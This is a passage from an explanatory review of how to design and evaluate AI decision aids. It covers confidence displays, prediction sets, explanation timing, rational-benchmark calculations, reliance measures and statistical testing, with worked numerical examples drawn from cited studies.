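- the AI's probability that the patch was malignant (27% in the example)
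- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had retrieved
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing the AI's probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing the share of human raters who chose each diagnosis also helped. The malignancy probability and the similar images did not improve accuracy, although the same neural network generated them. People spent 16.5 seconds on a case with similar images and 4.6 seconds on one with the seven probabilities. They opened fewer of the similar images as they went on.

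A format should match the decision people have to make. The malignancy probability likely failed because a value of 27% can't help a doctor choose between a mole and a vascular lesion, though it could help her decide whether to take a biopsy.

A second look at each image probably explains little of the gain, since people shown the two unhelpful displays also got a second look. A more serious limitation is that nobody saw the AI's top diagnosis without probabilities, so the 13-point gain combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the probabilities. Even with this gain, people were only about as accurate as the AI alone, which would score 77.7% on an even mix of the seven diagnoses.

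Some evidence suggests that people used the full list. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's top one, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. They switched more often when the AI gave their diagnosis a much lower probability than the top one. In the example, a doctor who first answered "melanoma" would see 25% beside her answer, and one who answered "vascular lesion" would see 1%. If the display showed only "mole, 62%", both doctors would have the same reason to switch.

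In a second experiment, with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the probabilities so that they favoured a random wrong diagnosis. A median gain of 9.5% became a loss of 6.3%, and the altered probabilities misled experts as well as beginners.

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) records that later skin-cancer studies have used other formats, including a list of the top three diagnoses. When two such studies reach different results, the display format may be the reason rather than the AI.

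### Prediction sets

A screen can easily show seven probabilities but not a thousand. A prediction set shortens the display by listing only the likely answers, and its designer chooses how often the list should contain the right one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains split conformal prediction, the usual method for building these sets.

To get 95% coverage, a developer could take 999 held-out cases, look up the probability the model gave to the right answer in each, and sort these values from highest to lowest. The 950th value becomes the cut-off. If it is 8%, the set for a new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 8%, which in the example means mole, melanoma and benign keratosis. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the value for a new case's right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible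 places in the ranking, so the set contains the right answer about 95% of the time. This works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

The guarantee holds only on average. If four-fifths of cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, the sets for hard cases need to contain it only 79% of the time to reach 95% overall. The person also can't tell how likely each listed answer is. Probabilities of 62%, 25% and 9% produce the same set as 34%, 33% and 29%. In a yes-or-no task, an unsure model's set often contains both answers, which gives the person no advice.

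Hullman and colleagues point out that an ideal decision-maker with no other information could act directly on calibrated probabilities, while it is unclear how best to use a prediction set. Sets do suit someone who wants to avoid the worst of the listed outcomes, such as a doctor who removes any patch of skin that might be melanoma.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets on three tasks: naming objects, identifying emotions in online comments and classifying names in text. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's top three answers and 50 saw a prediction set. People were more accurate with sets than with three answers on all three tasks. On emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with three answers, while the AI's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time. Both displays contained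 the right answer about equally often, but the sets were shorter on average and their length showed how unsure the model was. No group saw a single prediction with its confidence, so the study doesn't show whether sets are better than that baseline.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include that group. In the study, 599 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Most of the images had blur, snow or frost added. On easy distorted images, people were right 89.6% of the time with the top prediction and its probability, 85.7% with ten predictions and their probabilities, and 79.5% with a prediction set. On hard distorted images, the ranking of the displays by accuracy depended on what they contained.

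| Display | Contained the right label (smaller sets) | Accuracy | Contained the right label (larger sets) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top prediction with probability | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ten predictions with probabilities | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

The smaller sets averaged 30 labels and the larger ones 91. Sets beat both other AI displays here, but the top prediction was wrong on all ten images with smaller sets and nine of the ten with larger ones. Much of the advantage may therefore come from showing the right label, rather than from expressing uncertainty better. With the larger sets, people did no better than those who had no AI. The 95% guarantee also doesn't apply to distorted images when the held-out images were clear, and the high coverage in this experiment might not recur with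 other kinds of distortion.

For a confidence baseline, these results favour showing a percentage in yes-or-no tasks and a probability for each class when there are only a few classes. With many classes, the screen can list the likeliest answers with their probabilities. A prediction set belongs in a separate condition unless users would otherwise see one.

### Showing the output at once or after a first answer

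Many products show the AI's output together with the case. Experimenters can do the same, or they can ask participants to answer first and let them change their answer after seeing the output.

Suppose a person accepts 84 of 100 AI predictions. If her first answers matched the AI's on 70 cases, she switched in 14 of the 30 disagreements, a rate of 47%. If they matched on 80 cases, she switched in 4 of 20, a rate of 20%. When the output appears before she answers, researchers have no first answers to compare and can't tell which rate is hers. They can still estimate the AI's average effect by including cases without it, as Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did by alternating 48 pictures with AI help and 16 without.

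Asking for the person's answer first also protects independent judgement, because she has to study the case before the AI can influence her, but it takes longer. Participants in the study by Tschandl and colleagues spent an average of 5.6 seconds on their first answer and another 4.6 seconds when they saw the seven probabilities. Switch rates also use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, which can leave few observations. The staged experiment by Cohen and colleagues produced 206 such disagreements from 27 people.

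The larger concern is that asking people for their own answer first may change the behaviour under study. *Engaging with AI* cites evidence that making people slow down and reflect can reduce overreliance, and people may also defend an answer once they have given it. An experiment that asks first could therefore underestimate overreliance on a product that shows its output immediately. It could also underestimate the value of the display. When the output appears at once, low confidence can prompt people to look harder, as may have happened in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where diagnoses took longer when the AI was unsure. Highlighted words can also direct people's reading, but neither can save effort they have already spent reaching their own answer.

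A third option is to show the output only on some cases. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) let some of their 545 participants request it, while for others a program showed it when it was likely to improve the decision. The program led to higher accuracy than requests did on noisy pictures (80% against 77%), where the output was a prediction set, but not on fraudulent emails (82% against 83%), where it was a single label. On the emails, people followed 96% of the advice they had requested and 85% of the advice they had not. People probably request help when they are unsure, which would make them more willing to follow it. If a test of explanations showed advice only on request, the groups could see it on different cases.

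An experiment meant to predict how a product will perform should use the product's own timing. Researchers who want to learn how people change their minds should ask participants for their answer first.

### Keeping the conditions equal

Whichever design researchers choose, the format, moment, instructions and training should be the same in the confidence baseline and the explanation condition.

Suppose the baseline shows "mole, 62%" and the explanation condition adds the evidence for a mole and for melanoma. The explanation then also reveals that melanoma is the runner-up, and people may benefit from that fact alone. Showing the probabilities of both diagnoses in both conditions removes the problem. The confidence value should also keep its size and position when the explanation appears, or people may overlook it.

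A difference in timing can be just as misleading. If only the explanation group answers before seeing the AI's output, overreliance could fall because of the extra thought rather than the explanations. If researchers ask one group to rate their self-confidence, they should ask the other too.

Training is harder to equalise because people have to learn how to read an explanation. Both groups can still get the same practice cases and feedback. While the explanation group learns to read its charts, the baseline group can spend the same time learning what confidence means, for example by seeing how often predictions made with 60% and 90% confidence are correct.

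## Calculating how much confidence or an explanation could help

Before recruiting participants, a researcher can calculate how much a display could improve decisions if people used it perfectly. If the possible improvement is close to zero, better wording or training won't make the display useful, and the researcher should choose other cases or another task.

The calculation is based on an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each option turns out well in every situation she can tell apart, and who always chooses the best one. Her expected score is called the rational benchmark. It is the upper limit on the average score of people in the experiment, who have the same information.

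### The value of a signal

A signal is anything the decision-maker can see, such as a confidence value. Its value is the best expected score with it minus the best expected score without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman write this as

$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the decision, $s$ is the truth and $u(a,s)$ is the score for decision $a$ when the truth is $s$. $V$ is the signal, $v$ is its value on one case, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. To reach $R_V$, the decision-maker looks at $v$ and picks the decision with the highest average score among cases with that value. To reach $R_\varnothing$, she has to pick one decision and use it on every case.

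Suppose an AI states 90% confidence on half of the cases and 60% on the other half, and both values are calibrated. Ana and Ben are each right on 70% of cases without help, but Ben also has more difficulty with the cases where the AI is less confident.

| | Accuracy at 90% confidence | Accuracy at 60% confidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ben | 82% | 58% | 70% |

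If Ana can't see the AI's confidence values, her best option is to follow the AI every time, which gives her a score of 75%. If she can see them, she should follow the AI when it is 90% confident and keep her own answer when it is 60% confident. Her score is then the average of 90% and 70%, which is 80%, so seeing the confidence values raises her score by five points.

The same rule would give Ben 74%, the average of 90% and 58%. He does better by following the AI every time, as he would without the confidence values, so they don't help him. Zhang and colleagues' census task probably had this problem, since people were slightly less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low.

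Researchers can calculate the AI's figures using only cases with known answers. They can estimate people's accuracy from a pilot or earlier studies, or try a range of guesses. In this example, showing confidence can add half a point of accuracy for every point by which someone's accuracy on the low-confidence half exceeds 60%, so a researcher who expects people to score at most 66% on those cases can expect a gain of at most three points.

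### Signals that help only in combination

The example leaves out people's own sense of certainty. Suppose Ben feels sure of half his answers, and the AI's accuracy doesn't depend on how sure he feels. When the AI's confidence is 90%, Ben is right 82% of the time whether he feels sure or not. When the AI's confidence is 60%, he is right 66% of the time if he feels sure and 50% if he doesn't.

Without the AI's confidence values, Ben's certainty doesn't help him, because his sure answers are right only 74% of the time overall and the AI is right 75% of the time. The AI's confidence alone doesn't help him either. With both, he can keep his own answer when he feels sure and the AI's confidence is low, and follow the AI otherwise, which raises his score from 75% to 76.5%.

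*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case that amounts to guessing whether two coins landed on different sides. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. If they work from independent evidence, a flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, while flags from both mean 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, one flag isn't enough to justify it, but two are.

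A pilot should therefore record how sure people are of each answer. Otherwise the calculation may wrongly suggest that confidence is useless.

### Errors left for an explanation

Even if Ana uses confidence perfectly, she makes 20 errors in 100 cases. Five come from accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is 90%, and 15 come from using her own answer when the AI's confidence is 60%. An explanation can help her choose between her answer and the AI's only when one of them is right.

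If her errors and the AI's are independent at each confidence level, she would have been right on 3.5 of the AI's five errors, and the AI would have been right on nine of her 15. Always choosing correctly between her answer and the AI's would fix 12.5 of these 20 errors. In the other 7.5 cases, both are wrong, so an explanation would have to make her reject an answer she and the AI agree on.

| | Best score with confidence | Perfect choices, independent errors | Perfect choices, greatest possible overlap |
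|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Ben | 75% | 90.7% | 75% |

With the greatest possible overlap, neither of them can gain anything more by choosing between the answers.

No real explanation will lead to perfect choices. An explanation that fixed a fifth of Ana's 12.5 correctable errors, without making her reject any right answers, would add 2.5 points. The experiment should be large enough to detect a gain of that size.

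### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker

Suppose a program highlights the part of an X-ray that most influenced a model's diagnosis. It computes the highlight from the X-ray and the prediction. An ideal decision-maker who has both, and knows how they relate to the disease, learns nothing from the highlight. With $X$ for the case, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation, Guo, Ustun and Hullman state this as

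$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more informative. The model's prediction and confidence are both computed from its input, so they also add nothing for an ideal decision-maker who can see everything the model sees.

The theory itself therefore gives no reason to prefer confidence to explanations. Both can help people who miss some of the information in a case, and both can help when the model has inputs that people can't see. For example, if a model uses a blood test result that isn't on the screen, its prediction, its confidence and an explanation may all reveal something about that result.

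Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several reasons people make worse decisions than they could. Some take in only part of the evidence, and a highlight may make the rest easier to find. Others have the right beliefs but choose carelessly, perhaps because they are short of time. They might compare the highlighted reasons with what they already know to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right.

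An explanation can't help someone who knows nothing about how the evidence or the predictions relate to the truth. That person needs direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. A highlighted shadow on an X-ray means little to most people without medical training, but they can use a calibrated confidence of 90%.

### Information people lack and information they don't use

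People may decide badly because they lack useful information or because they don't use what they have. To tell these apart, researchers can give people's decisions to the ideal decision-maker as a signal, on the assumption that any information people used will show up in what they decided. If $D$ stands for those decisions, another signal $V$ could improve on them by

$$R_{D\cup V}-R_D$$

The difference is large when $V$ contains useful information that people's decisions do not yet reflect, and small when $V$ is uninformative or people have already used it.

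*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information. People's decisions contained about 15% before they saw the AI's predictions and only about 30% afterwards.

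Flickering faces were a useful clue that the AI used well and people did not, even though everyone could see the flicker. *Unexploited Information Value* reports, from the same data, that seeing the AI's prediction narrowed this gap but did not close it. An explanation that pointed out the flicker might have helped more.

The 2025 paper also tested missing information directly. In its experiment, 421 people estimated house prices from six features, then revised their estimates with an AI's help. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features and another used only the four that people understood. The two AIs were about equally accurate, but by the paper's measure the six-feature AI's predictions contained more than twice as much useful information beyond people's own estimates.

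With the six-feature AI, people reduced their average error by 6.0 percentage points without an explanation. Showing them ordinary feature weights did not improve on this (5.9 points), but the reduction rose to 6.9 points when highlights also marked the features that gave the AI information people lacked.

Averaged over the three displays, people improved slightly more with the six-feature AI than with the four-feature AI (6.2 points against 6.0). The highlights seem to account for all of this difference. With highlights, people improved by 6.9 points with the six-feature AI and 5.3 with the four-feature AI, which implies that without them the four-feature AI helped at least as much. People apparently needed the highlights to benefit from the extra information. No group saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show whether highlights help more than showing confidence would.

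Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied similar calculations to two experiments on text. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, people's decisions without explanations captured about a fifth of the available value, which left plenty of room for improvement. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations contained almost nothing useful beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Researchers could have predicted the result, a change in accuracy of between −2 and +1 percentage points, from a pilot without explanations.

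### Relying too much or relying in the wrong cases

The same benchmark can show why people score below it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. They divide the lost score into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases.

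Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 yes-or-no cases.

| | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (20 cases) | 16 | 4 |
| Low confidence (20 cases) | 8 | 12 |

Always following the AI gives 24 right answers. The ideal decision-maker follows it only when its confidence is high, and gets 28 right: 16 by following the AI and 12 by keeping their own answer. A real person switches to the AI's answer in 30 of the 40 cases, 15 at each confidence level. If they choose those cases without regard to who is right, they can expect 22 right answers.

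An ideal decision-maker who also had to switch 30 times would switch in all 20 high-confidence cases and ten of the others, and get 26 right. The real person loses two correct answers by switching too often (reliance loss) and four by switching in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). To compare tasks, the framework divides both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the better of two fixed strategies, always following the AI or never following it. Here the gap is 28 − 24 = 4.

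This person needs help choosing when to switch. If she switched in only 20 cases, still without regard to who is right, her expected score would fall from 22 to 20. Someone who counted only overreliance would still advise her to accept fewer predictions.

The framework gave a similar result for the law-school questions used by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this explained little of the gap in performance between them. Most of the gap came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Everyone with AI help could see the AI's confidence, so showing confidence was not enough to solve this problem.

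In Lai and Tan's experiment, the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the score for always accepting the AI's answer, so even an excellent display could hardly have produced complementary performance.

In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, people were about equally accurate whether they answered before seeing the AI's prediction or saw it immediately, but the framework revealed a difference between the two groups. Those who answered first came closer to the ideal rate of following the AI, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

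### When the person and the AI share evidence

An ideal decision-maker also knows how much of the AI's evidence she already has, but real people may not. If a doctor and an AI read the same X-ray and the doctor treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues show that, for scoring rules such as squared error, the gain from AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty can exceed the value, so an informative AI can make decisions worse. In their model, this happens when the AI is weak and people already have more than half of its evidence but don't account for the overlap.

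*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions. By its formula, a person who is right 76% of the time alone, and gives full weight to an AI that is right 67% of the time, reaches 79% if a tenth of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. If nine-tenths overlaps, she falls to 75%, while an ideal decision-maker would stay just above 76%. Double-counting the shared evidence therefore does little harm in this example. Most of the difference between 79% and 75% arises because the AI adds so little new evidence when the overlap is high.

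The model also implies that distrust can be useful when an AI is weak and redundant, because people who give the AI less weight than its accuracy deserves will count the evidence they share with it less heavily.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The AI's help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Little of the AI's evidence overlapped with people's (about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama), and the data showed that people didn't ignore the overlap completely. The main problem seemed to be distrust, as people gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight.

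However, the researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts. Participants never saw this figure, so some of what looks like distrust may be a lack of information. In a simulation, a rule combining this figure with people's stated confidence raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7% with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The researchers suggest that, with Llama, reading the answers and judging the reasoning helped people more than combining the two numbers did.

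Shared errors cause another problem when people don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026) study this in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asking when someone is certain to benefit from an AI's forecasts without knowing how closely they track the truth. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or tend to be in opposite directions, even a weak link between the forecasts and the truth is enough, as long as it is guaranteed. If the errors tend to be in the same direction, the AI has to be better or the person worse to guarantee a benefit.

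On forecasting and social science questions, people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Prompting the models to consider factors that others might miss reduced this correlation but did not consistently remove it. Calculations that assume independent errors, such as the one for Ana above, therefore probably overstate how much a display could help on tasks like these.

### What the calculation requires

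A researcher needs a scoring rule because the value of a signal depends on the penalty for each mistake. Suppose a forecast gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. If the score is the share of days on which someone correctly predicts whether it will rain, the forecast raises the best score from 50% to 60%. Guo and colleagues use an example in which a person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. With those penalties, taking the umbrella is the better choice at both 40% and 60%, so the forecast has no value. If researchers can't agree on the penalties, they can repeat the calculation for many scoring rules and report the lowest value.

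They also need the AI's prediction, its confidence, the person's own answer and the correct answer for the same cases. Overall accuracy is not enough, since Ana and Ben are equally accurate overall but benefit differently from confidence. If people know things that the dataset doesn't record, their decisions can serve as a rough substitute for that information.

With few cases, the calculation tends to overestimate the benefit. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 60% of the time at low confidence, with independent errors, so choosing between them by confidence gains nothing. In a sample of 50 such cases, one will usually do better than the other by chance. Picking whichever did better would then appear to beat always following the AI by about four percentage points on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the rule on one set of cases and scoring it on another.

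The problem is worse if the signal includes the full text or image, because every case is then unique and the ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer. The 2024 framework and the later work by Guo, Ustun and Hullman deal with this by grouping similar cases. Grouping discards some information, so the resulting benchmark may be too low. A benchmark based only on confidence bands is easier to estimate and is the relevant one for deciding whether showing confidence could help.

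## Measuring reliance and testing for a difference

After an experiment, researchers have to work out how people used the AI's predictions and whether the groups differ by more than chance would produce. Both steps are easy to get wrong, because some measures improve even when people's decisions don't, and a test can find "no significant difference" even when there is a useful gain.

### What each measure counts

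The person who scored 80 with bare predictions accepted 72 of the AI's 80 correct predictions and 12 of its 20 incorrect ones. Suppose she answered each yes-or-no case herself before seeing the prediction and got 70 right.

| Her first answer | AI's prediction | Cases | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 22 | 14 | 8 |
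| Right | Incorrect | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The most common measures all come from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Her result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 80/100 = 80% | Whether she chose well or accepted everything |
| Agreement | Final answers matching the AI ÷ all cases | 84/100 = 84% | Whether the AI was right, and whether it influenced her |
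| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 18/34 = 53% | Whether she switched to right answers |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | 22/34 = 65% | Whether she switched too often or too rarely |
| Acceptance of correct predictions | Correct predictions accepted ÷ correct predictions | 72/80 = 90% | Whether she would have given the same answer alone |
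| Acceptance of incorrect predictions | Incorrect predictions accepted ÷ incorrect predictions | 12/20 = 60% | Whether she would have made the same mistake alone |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers when the AI was right | 14/22 = 64% | How she treats incorrect predictions |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ right first answers when the AI was wrong | 8/12 = 67% | How she treats correct predictions |

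The word "overreliance" can mislead because researchers divide by different totals. She accepted 60% of the incorrect predictions. When the AI was wrong, she gave up four of her right first answers, which was a third of them. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides those four answers by all 34 disagreements, which puts her overreliance at only 12%. Two studies could therefore report 60% and 12% for identical behaviour, so researchers should publish the counts as well as the percentages. They should also report both overreliance and underreliance. Of the 22 experiments in that review, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

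The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They use only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's is correct, but not both, because agreement doesn't show whether someone relied on the AI. Judging a display requires both measures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led people to follow more of the AI's correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but people who saw examples kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

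These measures leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. In the example, that removes 8 of the 12 incorrect predictions she accepted, although a better display might have made her reconsider some of them. The measures also depend on few cases, here 12 for self-reliance. Researchers can't calculate them directly if people see the prediction before answering.

Cabitza and colleagues proposed two odds ratios for the same behaviour, and Fregosi and colleagues used them in their study of logic puzzles. Automation bias compares how often people give up a right answer with how often they keep it when the AI is wrong. Conservatism bias compares how often people keep a wrong answer with how often they correct it when the AI is right.

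$$\text{Automation bias}=\frac{\text{odds(right first, AI wrong, wrong at the end)}}{\text{odds(right first, AI wrong, right at the end)}}$$

$$\text{Conservatism bias}=\frac{\text{odds(wrong first, AI right, wrong at the end)}}{\text{odds(wrong first, AI right, right at the end)}}$$

The person in the example gave up a right answer in 4 of 100 cases (odds of 4/96) and kept a right answer in 8 (odds of 8/92). Dividing the first odds by the second gives an automation bias of 0.48, and the same steps give a conservatism bias of 0.53. Values above 1 would mean the harmful response was more common.

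The drawback is that unrelated cases affect the result. Fregosi and colleagues report a conservatism bias of 6.29 for miscalibrated advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice, although both figures describe the same decisions about correct advice shown with low confidence. The figures apparently differ because the two groups contain different numbers of other puzzles, which changes the odds. Dividing the counts directly (4/8 and 8/14 in the example) avoids this problem.

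### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures people's discrimination separately from their general willingness to accept predictions.

Signal detection theory assumes that each prediction seems more or less convincing to a person, and that she accepts every prediction above some cut-off. Correct predictions are more convincing on average, but some incorrect ones are more convincing than some correct ones. The theory assumes that how convincing predictions seem follows a bell curve for each group, and that the two curves have equal width. The distance between their centres, called *d′* ("d-prime"), measures her discrimination, which is how well she can tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The position of the cut-off shows how willing she is to accept predictions.

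Researchers can't see these curves, but they can use a person's acceptance rates to work out where the cut-off lies on each. They measure distance in standard deviations, which describe how widely values spread around their average. On any bell curve, 90% of values lie above the point 1.28 standard deviations below the centre, and 60% lie above the point 0.25 below it. If someone accepts 90% of correct predictions and 60% of incorrect ones, their cut-off is 1.28 below the centre of the curve for correct predictions and 0.25 below the centre of the curve for incorrect ones. The centres are therefore 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 standard deviations apart.

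Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the general formulas, where *H* is the share of correct predictions a person accepts, *F* is the share of incorrect ones, and *z* converts a share into a distance (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet):

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

A person with a negative *c* leans towards accepting, and one with a positive *c* towards rejecting. The table shows the formulas applied to the company's three screens.

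| What people see | *H* | *F* | *z(H)* | *z(F)* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Prediction and confidence | 0.925 | 0.45 | 1.44 | −0.13 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| Prediction and explanation | 0.975 | 0.85 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 0.92 | −1.50 |

Showing the model's confidence makes people better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones and hardly changes their overall willingness to accept predictions. Explanations make people much more willing to accept predictions and slightly worse at telling which are correct. If people who saw only predictions had lowered their cut-off for accepting them until they accepted 97.5% of the correct ones, they would also have accepted about 82% of the incorrect ones. The explanation group accepted 85% of the incorrect ones, so greater willingness to accept accounts for most of the change.

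A skilled person who ignores the AI will still match its correct predictions more often than its incorrect ones, so a high *d′* doesn't prove that someone used the display well. To reduce this problem, Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. In ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements where the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of those where they were right. These averages imply a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and were reluctant to switch.

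The choice of cases can change the conclusion about one person. Over all 100 cases, the woman in the example has a *c* of −0.77 and seems eager to accept. Over her 34 disagreements, her *c* is 0.04, almost neutral. Neither figure shows whether she accepts too much or too little, because that depends on how accurate she and the AI are. The rational benchmark can show this.

When people see the AI's output immediately, Berger and colleagues estimate how many switched by comparing them with a separate group that had no AI. If 40% of people disagree with a prediction without seeing it and 30% disagree after seeing it, Berger and colleagues infer that a quarter of those who would have disagreed switched. If more people disagree with the AI's help than without it, the switch rate is set to zero. This can make chance differences look like acceptance, because only chance increases in agreement affect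 the estimate.

The formulas also fail if someone accepts all or none of the predictions of one kind, since *z* is then infinite. This happens often when each person sees only a few AI errors. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the accepted and the rejected counts.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no added value"

To test whether two displays differ, researchers assume they are equally good and calculate the *p*-value, the chance under that assumption of a difference at least as large as the one observed. They usually call a difference significant if *p* is below .05. If *p* is larger, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a useful one.

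A confidence interval shows which differences the data leave open. (The name has nothing to do with a model's confidence.) In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence scored 0.89 on average, and people who also saw highlights supporting its prediction scored 0.88. The standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.06, with about 100 people in each group. The interval takes three steps:

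1. The difference is 0.88 − 0.89 = −0.01, or −1 percentage point.
2. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in that difference, is √(0.05²/100 + 0.06²/100) = 0.0078, or about 0.8 points.
3. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −2.5 to +0.5 points.

If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval is compatible with explanations lowering performance by two points or raising it by a few tenths of a point, but not easily with a two-point gain. With only ten people per group and the same averages, the interval would run from roughly −6 to +4. Neither result would be statistically significant, but only the larger experiment is good evidence against a two-point gain.

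The calculation uses rounded figures, and the published test result (*z* = −1.18) suggests that the unrounded difference was about −0.9 points. More importantly, the interval accounts only for random variation in who took part. Everyone judged the same 50 reviews, and another 50 might have given a different result. For example, if the effect of the highlights varied between reviews with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would widen to about −4 to +2.

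The same caution applies to discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Everyone saw the verdict of an AI that was right on 75% of the cars, and half also saw written explanations. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher with explanations. The explanations raised the odds of accepting a correct verdict by 26% and of accepting an incorrect one by about 10%, and the researchers conclude that discrimination did not improve.

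Dividing 1.26 by 1.10 gives a ratio of 1.15, and a ratio above 1 would mean better discrimination. Mishra and colleagues report a standard error that implies a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 1.59. The experiment therefore didn't detect better discrimination, but it can't rule out a considerable improvement. They note that failing to detect a small difference is not evidence that there is none.

### Testing whether a gain is too small to matter

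To show that an explanation adds too little, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would be enough. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out larger differences in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within those limits. For the beer reviews, that interval runs from about −2.3 to +0.3, so the test shows that the two displays are equivalent within three points but not within two.

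Someone deciding whether to add an explanation needs only the upper limit, because an explanation isn't worth adding whether it makes people perform worse or has no effect. If a gain must be at least two points to be worthwhile, the 95% interval can lead to four conclusions.

| 95% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +2.5 to +5.0 | The explanation helps enough |
| +0.3 to +1.5 | It helps, but not enough |
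| −2.5 to +0.5 (the beer reviews) | Any gain is too small |
| −1.0 to +4.0 | The experiment can't settle the question |

Berger and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which gives a probability for each possible size of difference, and treat any difference within one point of zero as practically no difference. They compared AI advice with a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. The procedure was more accurate by 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3. The whole interval is above one point, so the gain is large enough to matter by their standard.

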